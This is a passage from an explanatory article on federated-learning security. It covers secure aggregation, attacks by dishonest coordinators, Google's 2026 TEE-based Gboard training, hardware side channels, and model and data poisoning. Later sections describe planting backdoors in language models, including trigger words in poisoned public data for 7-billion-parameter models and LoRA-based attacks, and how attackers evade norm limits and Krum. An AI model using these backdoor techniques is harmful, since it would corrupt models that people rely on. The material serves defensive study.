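| Mixed, with one participant that holds the outcomes and also acts as coordinator | 1,200% | 97.1% |

An overhead of 1,200% means thirteen times as much computation. The more relevant figure for hospitals A, B and C is the 30% in the first row, because they each have their own patients and train the same model. In the more complicated arrangements, participants also have to exchange encrypted intermediate results, which probably explains much of the higher overhead.

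Zorz notes that real hospitals have messier data and networks than the simulated ones, which tends to increase overhead. The results also can't be compared directly with the factor of 1.73 for secure aggregation, because that factor measures data transfer rather than computation.

### Different models for different participants

In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) found a way to get around secure aggregation without breaking any cryptography. A participant's update depends on both its data and the model it receives, so a dishonest coordinator can influence the updates that go into the sum.

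A coordinator that wants C's update can send C the normal model and send A and B a sabotaged one that cannot learn. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever the sum of their weighted inputs and bias is zero or negative. If the coordinator sets such a neuron's weights to zero and its bias to a negative number, the neuron outputs zero for every patient record. Slightly changing a weight doesn't change that output, so the gradient is also zero. A and B train as usual and return updates of 0, so the total equals C's update, 9. The attack works with any number of participants, even if they are all real and correctly registered.

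A and B can detect this because an all-zero update is very unusual. If they refuse to send it, too few participants remain for the coordinator to remove the masks, so C's update stays hidden.

A second version of the attack, which is harder to notice, tests whether C's training batch contains a particular image. The coordinator trains C's copy of the model so that two parameters react only to that image, and disables those two parameters in everyone else's copy, so any reaction in the summed updates must come from C. In tests on three sets of small photographs, the attack never missed the image, and its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128. Similar images caused a few false alarms. The other participants see two extra zeros in their updates, which don't stand out because honest updates also contain many zeros.

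Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation adds no protection against a malicious coordinator. Their conclusion is consistent with the 2017 proof, which covers the summation but not the training that produces the updates. Secure aggregation still protects participants from a coordinator that only studies what it receives.

One proposed remedy has participants sign a hash of the model they received and compare hashes through the coordinator, which may take an extra round of messages. Another has each pair of participants derive their masks from both their shared secret and the model. If the two receive different models, their masks don't cancel and the coordinator gets a meaningless total. Both remedies require authenticated identities, and neither prevents the coordinator from sending the same harmful model to everyone.

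The second remedy doesn't carry over directly to Willow, which has no pairwise masks. Willow can also support asynchronous training, in which phones work from different versions of the model. In that case, a mismatch between two phones' models isn't evidence of an attack.

Checking the coordinator's arithmetic would not expose the attack either. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025), participants attach a kind of signature that the coordinator can add up along with the updates, then use the combined signature to verify the total. But in Pasquini and colleagues' attack, the coordinator correctly adds 0, 0 and 9, so the check succeeds. The check would be more useful if hospitals calculated the next model themselves from the verified total. A phone that joins only once can't do this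 because it doesn't have the previous model.

### Noise and the unseen server

Even a correct total can reveal training data, since whole sentences have been recovered from averages. Google's earlier system therefore combined secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy, in which each phone adds a little noise to its update before masking it. Some of the noise cancels out in the sum. If 900 phones each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 30. If each phone instead had to add enough noise to protect itself on its own, with a standard deviation of 30, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 900.

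The coordinator never sees a total without noise. For many Gboard models, Google instead used noise added centrally, which a dishonest coordinator could leave out.

Distributed noise also helps against the attack with different models, since the phones with sabotaged models still add their share of the noise. The total then contains one phone's update and the noise of all 900, although anything the coordinator can still learn from it must be about that phone. Invented participants are a bigger threat to this defence. If the coordinator runs 899 of the 900 phones and adds no noise for them, only the last phone's own noise, with a standard deviation of 1, protects its update.

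According to Daly and colleagues' 2026 paper, phone owners could opt out of this system and, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their phones to see whether it applied secure aggregation. They could not verify what the server was running, so they had to trust Google to add any central noise and to send every phone the same model. Google has since built a replacement that lets outsiders inspect the programs that process the data on its servers.

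## Google's 2026 keyboard system: encrypted uploads and attested hardware

Daly and colleagues announced the new system on 2 October 2026. Phones now encrypt their training data, which for a keyboard comes from what the owner types, and upload it. Servers then train the Gboard model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Previously, phones trained the model themselves and sent back updates.

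Before uploading any data, the phone checks which programs will be able to decrypt it. It does this through remote attestation, in which the server's chip signs a statement of the code it is running.

### Remote attestation

Google's TEEs use two chip technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Both protect virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. One server can run many virtual machines, and a program called the hypervisor manages them. The hypervisor can normally read and change everything in their memory, so anyone who controls it, such as an administrator or an intruder, can too.

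*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's chips protect a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor. A separate security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and gives it only to the hardware that handles memory. The data is unencrypted only inside the chip. The hardware detects if the hypervisor swaps pieces of memory or restores an old copy, but the hypervisor can still turn the virtual machine off.

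Attestation lets somebody far away check what a virtual machine is running:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor hashes its initial software. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program inside creates a key pair and requests a report that contains the measurement and a hash of its public key.
3. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret built into the chip at the factory.
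4. The person or program checking the report verifies the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

If both checks succeed, the checker can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the expected program can read. A certificate in FLARE shows who operates a server, while an attestation report shows what software the server started with.

A measurement is useful only if people can trace it to source code they can read. Google publishes the code and makes its builds reproducible, so anyone who compiles it gets an identical file with the same hash. Attestation doesn't show that the code is safe, because a program with a backdoor also has a valid measurement.

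### From the phone to the training program

The phone cannot check the training program's attestation report itself, because the program may not start until days after the upload. It checks a key management service instead, which also runs in TEEs. Google first used this service in a system for collecting usage statistics, which Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. For keyboard training, the process has six steps:

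1. An engineer writes a training program and puts it in an access policy. The policy also contains hashes of the server software that may run the program. Google publishes the policy in a public transparency log, which also records the key service's software.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from the key service. It checks that the service's attested software is in the log and that a chain of signatures connects the key to that software.
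3. The phone checks that the access policy is in the log too.
4. The phone encrypts its data, binds it cryptographically to the policy and uploads it to storage.
5. When training starts, a TEE asks the key service for the decryption key. The service compares the TEE's attestation report with the policy and releases the key only if they match.
6. The program trains the model, adds noise for differential privacy and releases the result.

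A transparency log is a public list that people can add to but cannot secretly edit. Such logs usually combine the hashes of their entries in a tree. Suppose a log contains four policies. It hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those into a single value, the root. Changing an old entry would change the root. To check that policy 3 is in the log, a phone needs only the hash of policy 4 and the combined hash of policies 1 and 2. It can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. With a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes.

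The log is meant to stop a dishonest operator from showing auditors a harmless policy while giving one phone a policy that exposes its data. Phones refuse any policy that isn't in the log, so auditors can find every policy that phones accept.

The phone's data can end up on several machines. One TEE runs the training program, checks the attestation reports of other TEEs, and then gives them parts of the work. Google's experiments used as few as 14 machines.

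### Restarts and expiry dates

The key service also records what each training program has already released, because an operator who saw the same result many times could average out the random noise added to it. If the operator could restart the program and obtain 100 copies of a round's result, each with fresh noise, their average would be about ten times more precise than a single copy.

Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that saves its progress after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it may restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier, because restarting from round 195 would release the model from round 200 a second time. An operator could try to erase the key service's records by restarting the service, but this would also destroy the keys to the uploaded data.

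The service deletes decryption keys when they expire. With a 30-day limit and six days of uploads, a program has 24 days to finish training. However, the operator controls the service's clock, so outsiders can't verify the deletion. Cheu and colleagues limit the opportunity for cheating by having phones check the keys' dates against their own clocks. If the operator sets the clock far back, new keys will appear expired to the phones, which won't upload. If the operator sets it far ahead, the phones reject the new keys as not yet valid, and the service deletes the old ones. A clock that runs slightly slow might still give the operator some extra time.

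### When raw data leaves the device

Gboard's new system sends raw data off the phone, so it fits only the 2024 definition of federated learning, which is based on control. Google now promises that only published programs can decrypt the data, rather than that the data never leaves the phone.

In the earlier system, the operator could leave out the central noise or send different models to different phones. Now the operator can do neither, because the published program adds the noise and phones no longer receive models to train. The operator can still upload data from invented phones, but the program adds all the noise itself, so the guarantee for a real phone holds even if every other upload is fake.

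A security failure would now do more damage. An attacker who breaks the TEEs or the key service could read the training data directly, whereas one who defeated secure aggregation would get model updates and still have to reconstruct the text from them. A single training run can use uploads from millions of phones. Phone owners can opt out, as they could before.

### Measuring a privacy budget in zCDP

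A training run releases many results, and each reveals a little about the data. Adding up the ε of every release usually overstates the total. Google instead uses zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter, ρ (rho). An algorithm M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data and every number α greater than 1,

D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρ · α.

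The left side is the Rényi divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the possible results differ between the two datasets. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. A higher α gives more weight to rare results that would reveal a lot, and the limit rises in proportion to α.

For a single sum with normally distributed noise, ρ is easy to calculate:

ρ = ½ · (largest change one person can cause / standard deviation of the noise)².

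If one phone can change the sum by at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, ρ is 0.125. Values of ρ add up, so two such releases have a total ρ of 0.25. A privacy budget is the maximum total ρ that a project allows. A sample policy in Daly and colleagues' paper sets it at 0.58. Because the policy is public, an auditor can check both the limit and the code that enforces it.

To compare this with the ε values for Gboard's earlier models, a standard formula converts ρ into an ε for any chosen δ:

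ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

Google's live test compared two models, one with a zCDP privacy budget (ρ) of 0.215 and the other with 0.641. With δ at one in ten billion, these correspond to an ε of about 4.7 and 8.3. The smaller budget is therefore about a third of the larger one in zCDP, but more than half of it in ε. The factor e^ε falls from about 4,100 to 106, which is a large improvement but still far from the strict guarantees that an ε below 1 gives.

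### Results for Gboard

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese and an English language model.

| Comparison | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: training data | From 8.5 million phones | 17.8 million uploads |
| English model: most rounds that used one phone's data, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
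| English model: noise multiplier for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English model in the live test: zCDP | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in the live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Each of the two Japanese runs had 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, or 19.5 million contributions per run. In the earlier system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during the 38 days of training, meaning they had wi-fi, power and enough battery. Only 8.5 million of them contributed, an average of 2.3 times each. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any.

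The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so phones rarely failed halfway. Most of the available phones that didn't upload in time had no suitable data. The earlier system favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, while the new one treats all uploads alike. It still misses phones that aren't available during the collection period.

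The English model shows why this also helps privacy. The program has 11.8 million uploads and uses 6,500 per round, so it can run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any, and it uses each upload at most three times in 5,000 rounds. In the earlier system, a phone could return every six days, and some might have contributed eight times. When each phone contributes fewer times and at longer intervals, the algorithm needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. The noise multiplier, which is the ratio of the noise to the most one phone can contribute, falls by almost half.

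Google then tested English models on a subset of Gboard's users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment. With a third of the privacy budget, the best model from the new system did about as well as the existing one on words typed per minute and on how often people changed Gboard's suggestions. The paper's abstract also lists better accuracy as a benefit, but in this test the new system improved only privacy.

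The comparison has some weaknesses. Google recalculated the existing model's 0.641 for the newer noise method, and the 0.215 comes from the best of the new system's arms. Google also tried only one training configuration per model, so neither system's best possible result is known.

The models are also small, with at most 10 million parameters so far. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the TEEs and faster connections between machines. Google's statistics system already runs a language model with 4 billion parameters in TEEs, but only to sort and summarise text, which takes far less computation than training such a model.

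### Messages whose length reveals their content

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. An insider can exploit such indirect clues, known as side channels. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, March 2026) describes two side channels in Google's platform.

Suppose Google wants to count how many people use each app on each operating system. Several TEEs each count part of the uploads, then send encrypted tables to another TEE, which combines them and adds noise. An insider wants to know whether a target uses Reddit on Android or on an iPhone. The insider submits fake uploads for five Android apps, including Reddit, and makes sure the same TEE processes the target's upload. If the target uses Android, the table already has a row for Reddit on Android, and the encrypted message is 190 bytes long. If the target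 uses an iPhone, the table needs a new row, which makes the message 217 bytes, so anyone who can watch the network traffic can tell which phone the target uses.

Google now adds random padding to these messages. The average amount depends on Δ, the most that one person can change the length:

average padding ≈ Δ + (Δ/ε) · ln(1/(2δ)).

If Δ were 27 bytes, ε were 1 and δ were 0.0001, the padding would average about 257 bytes. The amount varies randomly, so a message of 460 bytes could come from either table. The real Δ is larger because it has to allow for the longest permitted names. Padding matters less for large tables, since its size relative to the table halves each time the number of groups doubles.

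Memory use reveals similar information. A program that counts groups reserves memory for a table of a certain size and enlarges the table when it fills up. An insider can use fake uploads to fill the table to just below that point. If the target's upload then adds a new group, the program reserves more memory, and a standard monitoring tool on the host computer shows the jump. In one test, the table had 712,696 possible keys before the target's upload, and one new key was enough to trigger the jump. Bell-Clark and colleagues proposed enlarging the table at a random point before it is full, but had implemented only the padding.

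They list four further side channels that they leave to future research:

| What an insider can observe | Access needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages | Network traffic | Random padding, implemented |
| Amount of memory in use | Remote access to the host computer | Random resizing, proposed |
| Timing of messages | Network traffic | Open |
| Where in memory the program reads and writes data | Full control of the host | Open |
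| Which parts of its code the program runs | Full control of the host | Open |
| Which memory contents change | Full control of the host | Open; newer AMD chips can hide the encrypted contents |

The paper studies queries that add up numbers by group, not model training. A training program's messages may reveal less through their length, because a gradient has the same number of values whatever the text. But the time and memory needed to process a person's text could still depend on that text, and nobody has published an equivalent study of Gboard's training program.

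### Watching a TEE from outside

An insider with full control of the host can learn more. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) tested several applications on AMD's TEEs, including the code Gboard uses to discover new words. This code counts what people type and reports only common words, with noise added.

The attack uses the hypervisor's control over memory, which is divided into pages of about 4,000 bytes. The hypervisor can mark every page as missing, so the program has to stop and request a page each time it needs one. The hypervisor cannot read the page, but it can record which one the program requested and whether it contained code or data.

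Zhang and colleagues used website addresses instead of words. They gave the code ten copies of "normal.com", then nine copies and one "embarrassing.com". The second input produced a visibly longer recording because the program had to handle an extra entry.

The researchers next used a simplified version of the code. In this test, the attacker submits 99 copies of one address and tries to determine whether the target's upload is the same address or a different one. A simple classifier trained on recordings of both cases was right every time. The researchers then added a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average. This hid the number of entries during the noise-adding stage, but the classifier could still succeed using the earlier counting stage.

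A harder test used the 1,000 most popular websites, 301 of which had addresses that might reveal a visitor's country or language. The attacker could always tell whether the target had visited one of the 301. When guessing which one, the attacker closed 44% of the gap between the best blind guess and certainty.

These attacks require an insider who can submit fake uploads and direct the target's upload to a machine under observation. An independent gateway between phones and servers could make it difficult to direct the target's upload, provided that the gateway's operator doesn't cooperate with the insider. The attacks show that the differential privacy guarantee can fail for a chosen person even when the TEE works as designed, but not that anyone could easily read all Gboard uploads.

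A malicious program inside the TEE can leak far more. In a separate test on Google's Privacy Sandbox, an advertising system, Zhang and colleagues wrote a function that signalled data by changing particular blocks of memory. The hypervisor detected which encrypted blocks changed and so received the data at 497 kilobits per second, without errors. The main program in Gboard's system is public, so an auditor might spot such code. But the operator can also load private code that processes each person's data separately, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that side channels limit the guarantee for that code.

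AMD, Intel and Arm treat leaks through memory pages and processor caches as outside the protection their TEEs offer, and leave application developers to deal with them. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines side channels in Intel's TDX, including patterns of page requests and competition for the shared cache.

Google's researchers expect others to find new side channels. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) presents a system that runs secure aggregation inside TEEs. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can decrypt only the noisy total, so someone who breaks into the TEE finds no individual data. Google built the system for statistics about Android's safety features. As it stands, it wouldn't work for Gboard's new training method, because the training program has to read each phone's data to compute a gradient.

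Even without a side-channel attack, the operator can see which uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. Hiding which uploads are used would allow a stronger privacy guarantee with the same amount of noise, because the operator would not know whether a particular phone's data influenced a particular result. Daly and colleagues suggest having the program request more uploads than it needs, or shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify.

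### Relying on chip makers

Everyone who accepts an attestation report relies on the company that made the chip. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator don't work together. If they did, the chip maker could sign a report for a TEE that doesn't exist.

An attacker may be able to forge attestation reports without the chip maker's help. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack on Milan, AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An operator with such a secret could run the key service on an unprotected machine, forge a report with the correct measurement, and read the decryption keys from memory. Phones would not detect the forgery. Google's policies can require a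 minimum firmware version, but this may not help, since the stolen secret can also produce keys for newer versions. The risk to Gboard depends on whether its phones and key service accept reports from Milan chips.

TEEs also offer limited protection against someone who can open the server. Recent attacks such as TEE.Fail and Battering RAM place a device between the processor and its memory. AMD's design does not defend against these attacks and assumes that whoever houses the machine won't carry them out. In a cloud data centre, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the hypervisor. Users therefore have to trust that company not to tamper with its hardware, even though the TEE is meant to let them avoid trusting its software.

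An attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) warns that an attacker could combine valid reports from different machines to make a program appear to run in a secure data centre. It proposes binding the TEE's report to a second security chip in the same server, so a checker can confirm that the report and the chip belong to one machine in a known location.

### Reading the logs

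A phone checks that Google has endorsed and published a policy, but not whether the program in the policy protects privacy. If Google published a program that released everyone's text, phones would upload to it until somebody noticed. People can detect such misconduct from the log, but only if they read it and understand the code.

An auditor who checks only the final step of a program can miss a privacy flaw in an earlier one. Cheu and colleagues give an example from the statistics system, which automatically limits how many groups one person may contribute to. It sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of groups people contribute to. Suppose the system calculated this limit without noise, and an attacker wanted to know whether Alice belongs to one group, "normal", or also to a second, "embarrassing". The attacker submits 82 fake uploads with one group and 17 with two. Alice's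 upload makes 100. If she belongs to one group, the 83rd value in order is 1, and if she belongs to two, it is 2. The limit therefore reveals whether she belongs to the second group, even if the program adds plenty of noise to the final statistics. Google's real system also adds noise when it calculates the limit.

Auditors also can't see the settings and private processing code that the operator can load while the program runs, because these don't appear in the log. They have to confirm from the public program that nothing the operator loads could weaken the differential privacy. They can confirm this, except for the side channels, if the program always limits each person's contribution and adds enough noise afterwards.

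### A smaller system for farms

Google's design requires a key service, a log and a large server operation. *Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler system for agriculture, in which raw data stays on the farm and the TEE only combines updates. A small Raspberry Pi computer at each site trains the model. Before training, the computer requests an attestation report from the server and compares the measurement in the report with the hash of the open-source program it expects.

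The team from Cornell University and its partners ran two deployments. For six months, three research sites in New York trained a model to find plants in photographs, as part of a system that estimates soil nitrogen from leaf colour. For ten months, sites representing ten weather stations in California predicted how much water would evaporate from soil and plants. The weather records were public, so the second deployment tested the method on data that was not confidential.

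The TEE added less than 2% to the time for a round, because the Raspberry Pis did most of the computing. A round with the plant photographs took about 146 seconds with or without it. Differential privacy had a larger effect. With an ε of 10, it lowered the score for finding plants from 0.85 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. With an ε of about 10.5, it lowered the share of variation the weather model explained from 0.88 to 0.84. These guarantees cover one photograph or one day's weather record, not everything a farm contributes. The New York project also had only three contributions per round to average out the noise, compared with Google's 6,500.

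Lei and colleagues assume that participants are honest but curious, and they leave side channels out of scope. They also cite three software attacks from 2026 that break AMD's protection: BreakFAST, Fabricked and Staleus. A successful attacker would obtain the farms' updates but would still need gradient inversion to recover any photographs. The simpler design is harder to maintain because any change to the server's program changes its measurement, so every farm has to update its software at the same time. The team suggests recording approved versions in a verifiable log, as Google does.

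## Authorised participants who corrupt the model

A participant with a valid certificate and a current approval can still send a false update. Suppose hospital C wants to raise the average of the three updates from 6.67 to 10. The updates must then sum to 30. Hospitals A and B send 4 and 7, so C sends 19 instead of its true update of 9.

Mutual TLS keeps a model update intact in transit. Signatures and admission checks establish who sent the update and whether they had permission, but not whether it came from honest training.

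### One update that replaces the model

To calculate the 19, C had to know what A and B would send. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found a way around this. Late in training, honest updates mostly cancel each other out, so an attacker can ignore them. It trains a malicious model X, starting from the current model G, and sends the update

γ · (X − G),

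where the scaling factor γ makes up for the averaging. With three hospitals, γ is 3. If the parameter is 100 and C wants 110, it sends 3 × 10 = 30. If A and B send 0.2 and −0.1, the parameter becomes 110.03, almost exactly what C wanted. Earlier in training, when A and B still send 4 and 7, the same 30 would overshoot to 113.67.

In model poisoning, an authorised participant manipulates the model update directly. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training records and then trains normally. Bagdasaryan's team used model poisoning to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

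The team's first task was image recognition with 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes, as birds. The second task imitated a phone keyboard, using posts from 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular word after a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

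| Attack | Participants controlled | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, one round | 1 of 10 in that round | Almost 100% at once | Unaffected | Dipped and recovered during the next 95 rounds |
| Words, one round | 1 of 100 in that round | Almost 100% at once | Unaffected | More than 20 rounds, even for a weak backdoor |
| Ten word backdoors, one round | 1 of 100 in that round | At least 90% for each | Fell by less than 1% | Not reported |
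| Words, repeated attack | 0.01% of all users, or 8 people | 50% on average | Unaffected | Measured over 100 rounds, with the attack continuing |

Data poisoning was much weaker. In the image task, an attacker who only changed the data needed 20% of the participants to match what model poisoning achieved with 1%. In the word task, matching those eight users took 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000 people, according to the paper's results, although its introduction gives the figure as 400.

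How long a backdoor lasts depends on when the attacker plants it. In a training run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to stay. Backdoors with common trigger phrases also faded faster, probably because training on honest users' posts with similar phrases overwrote them.

The image experiment favoured the attacker because nobody else had pictures with the backdoor feature. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) instead studied attacks in which honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacker's target.

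### Language models and poisoned public data

The models in the 2018 experiment had at most 10 million parameters. Many projects now fine-tune language models with billions, and *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors on this kind of training as underexplored. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) reports one of the strongest results so far, in which no participant is malicious. An attacker publishes poisoned examples online, and honest participants collect them, train on them as instructed and send in genuine updates.

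The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Over 100 rounds, ten participants fine-tuned them to answer factual questions. Some training questions contained a trigger, either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf", and were paired with an output the attacker chose. In practice, that output might be an answer with a malicious link.

When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread across the participants, the trigger worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. With 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on normal questions fell only slightly. The participants never stopped training on the poisoned data, so the experiment doesn't show how long the backdoor would last if they did.

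At a fixed poisoning rate of 10%, the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time when one participant in ten had poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when four did. A single careless hospital might therefore do little harm, but a popular, poisoned public dataset could affect most of a consortium.

Dishonest participants can also exploit LoRA, the method that trains a small set of added parameters. In some systems, each participant sends two small tables of numbers, whose product is the change to the model. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that both tables can look harmless while their product is malicious. Suppose each table is a single number, and honest participants send 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1, giving products of 3 or 4. An attacker who sends 3 and 3 stays within the normal range for each number, but the product is 9. The team demonstrated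 the attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2. A coordinator would have to check the product as well as the two tables.

### Many identities, smaller lies

A single update of 19 may look suspicious. If C can also register two invented hospitals, the project appears to have five members. The updates must then add up to 50 to give an average of 10. A and B contribute 11, so C's three identities can each send 13. With more identities, each false update can be closer to 10. Similarly, when several attackers in the 2018 experiment took part in the same round, they divided the malicious update among themselves.

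Authentication makes such a Sybil attack harder in a consortium, because C would need certificates for hospitals that don't exist. A phone company can require evidence that an upload comes from a genuine phone with unmodified software, but an attacker who buys 1,000 phones can meet that requirement with all of them.

Authentication also makes an attacker traceable. If the coordinator keeps the individual updates, an investigator can later find the 19, see that C signed it and revoke C's certificate. This might deter a hospital that has signed a contract. It is less useful if an intruder used C's computer, and it doesn't remove the backdoor from the model.

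### Limits, medians and Krum

The coordinator can judge an update's content by comparing it with the others, or it can limit the update's size. Suppose five honest hospitals would send 4, 7, 9, 6 and 8, which average 6.8, but Hospital C sends 19 instead of 9. The table shows how common rules for combining updates would handle these values. The last column gives the accuracy that *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports for each rule on an image task with 1,000 participants and no attack.

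| Rule | What happens to C's 19 | Result | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Counts in full | 8.8 | 86.6% |
| Norm limit of 10 | Shrinks to 10 before averaging | 7 | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Dropped, along with the smallest update | 7 | 86.6% |
| Median | Ignored in favour of the middle value | 7 | 84.2% |
| Krum | Rejected because it is far from the others | 7 | 46.9% |

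The norm is the overall size of an update. An update with the numbers 3 and 4 has a norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so if the limit is 2.5, the coordinator halves both numbers. The median and trimmed mean work on each parameter separately.

Krum selects one complete update. It scores each update by adding up the distances to its nearest neighbours, leaving out the farthest ones. The number left out is one more than the number of possible attackers. With five hospitals and one possible attacker, each score therefore uses the two nearest neighbours. The 7 is 1 away from both 6 and 8, so its score is 2. The 19 is 11 away from 8 and 12 away from 7, so its score is 23. Krum picks the update with the lowest score and discards the rest, which helps explain its poor accuracy. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several selected updates and reached 86.2% in the same comparison.

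Suppose instead that C is an honest children's hospital whose patient data really does produce a change of 19. The rules respond in the same way, because they depend only on how far C's change is from the others. The model then learns little or nothing from C's patients, even though the project may have invited C because its data is different. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word task, replacing the average with a median lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attack.

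An attacker who knows the rule can also train a malicious model to satisfy it. The 2018 paper does this by minimising a combined error:

α · (error on the normal and backdoor tasks) + (1 − α) · (how unusual the model looks).

A lower α gives more weight to making the malicious update look normal. Krum can help such an attacker. Honest updates to a large model scatter widely, so a few malicious updates close to the current model can be nearer to their neighbours than the honest ones are. In a test with 1,000 participants in one round, attackers who made up a tiny fraction of the participants had a high chance of getting Krum to choose their model. They didn't have to scale up their update because Krum does not average.

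Krum did better against the poisoned public data. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it kept the backdoor's success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, while reducing ordinary accuracy by 1% to 2%. It failed once they were the majority. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong for cases where most participants have clean data. However, all participants in the main experiments had similar data, which makes honest updates easier to recognise. Krum might do worse in a consortium that includes a children's hospital, whose data would differ from the other members'.

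### What a norm limit can stop

A norm limit requires only that honest updates be similar in size, not that they resemble each other. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tested it against backdoors in two image tasks. One attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, but a suitable limit prevented this.

The limit was less effective against an attacker who took part in every round. It depended on how rare the targeted images were:

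- **Common images.** The attacker wanted the model to read 7 as 1, or to label green cars as birds. With a limit of 1.5 times the median update size, success stayed below 10%.
- **Rare images.** The targets were sevens written in the European style and aeroplanes of one particular airline. Under the same limit, success reached 50% after 75 rounds for the sevens and 500 rounds for the planes.

Honest participants usually don't have the rare images, so their updates don't correct the mistake. Attackers can make common images rare by adding an artificial mark to them. Doing so raised the attack's success by more than 85% in the digit task and 25% in the other.

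The limit is also hard to choose. If it is too high, attackers can still scale up their updates, and if it is too low, honest participants have to shrink theirs, which slows training. Honest updates also get smaller as the model improves, so Lycklama and colleagues recommend adjusting the limit to the median update size in each round.

Differential privacy limits the size of each participant's update and adds noise, but in the 2018 experiment this protected the model only partly. With 1,000 participants in a round, the backdoor remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of them. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its normal task.

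### Proving that a hidden update is small

All these rules need access to the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If the coordinator learns only that the sum is 30, it cannot tell whether the hospitals sent 4, 7 and 19 or 8, 10 and 12. It cannot take a median, shrink one hospital's update or find out which hospital sent an outlier. A project that adopts secure aggregation to protect hospitals from the coordinator therefore makes it easier for a hospital to corrupt the model.

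The RoFL protocol addresses this conflict for norm limits. Each participant proves that its hidden update is within the limit, and the coordinator discards any update whose proof fails.

The protocol encodes numbers as powers. With the toy arithmetic from the TLS handshake (powers of 5, keeping the remainder after dividing by 23), the honest updates 4, 7 and 9 become 4, 17 and 11. Multiplying these gives 748, which leaves a remainder of 12, the same as 5²⁰. The coordinator can multiply the encoded updates, then try possible totals until it finds 20.

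In the real protocol, the encoding also includes a secret mask, so nobody can decode an individual update by trying all the possibilities. The encoded number is a commitment, so a hospital can't change its update after sending it. The hospital attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update is within the limit but reveals nothing else. With a limit of 10, hospital C can't produce a valid proof for an update of 19.

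To enforce a limit on the overall norm, participants have to prove that both the sum of the squared parameters and each individual parameter are small enough. Checking only the sum would let an attacker hide a large update, because the arithmetic uses remainders. If the protocol kept remainders after dividing by 100, for example, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 100, which would count as zero.

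For an update with 262,000 parameters and a limit on each parameter, a powerful computer needed 154 seconds to create the proofs and a weaker one about 8 minutes. The coordinator took 19 seconds to check each participant's proofs. Each participant sent 51 MB, 48 times as much as without protection.

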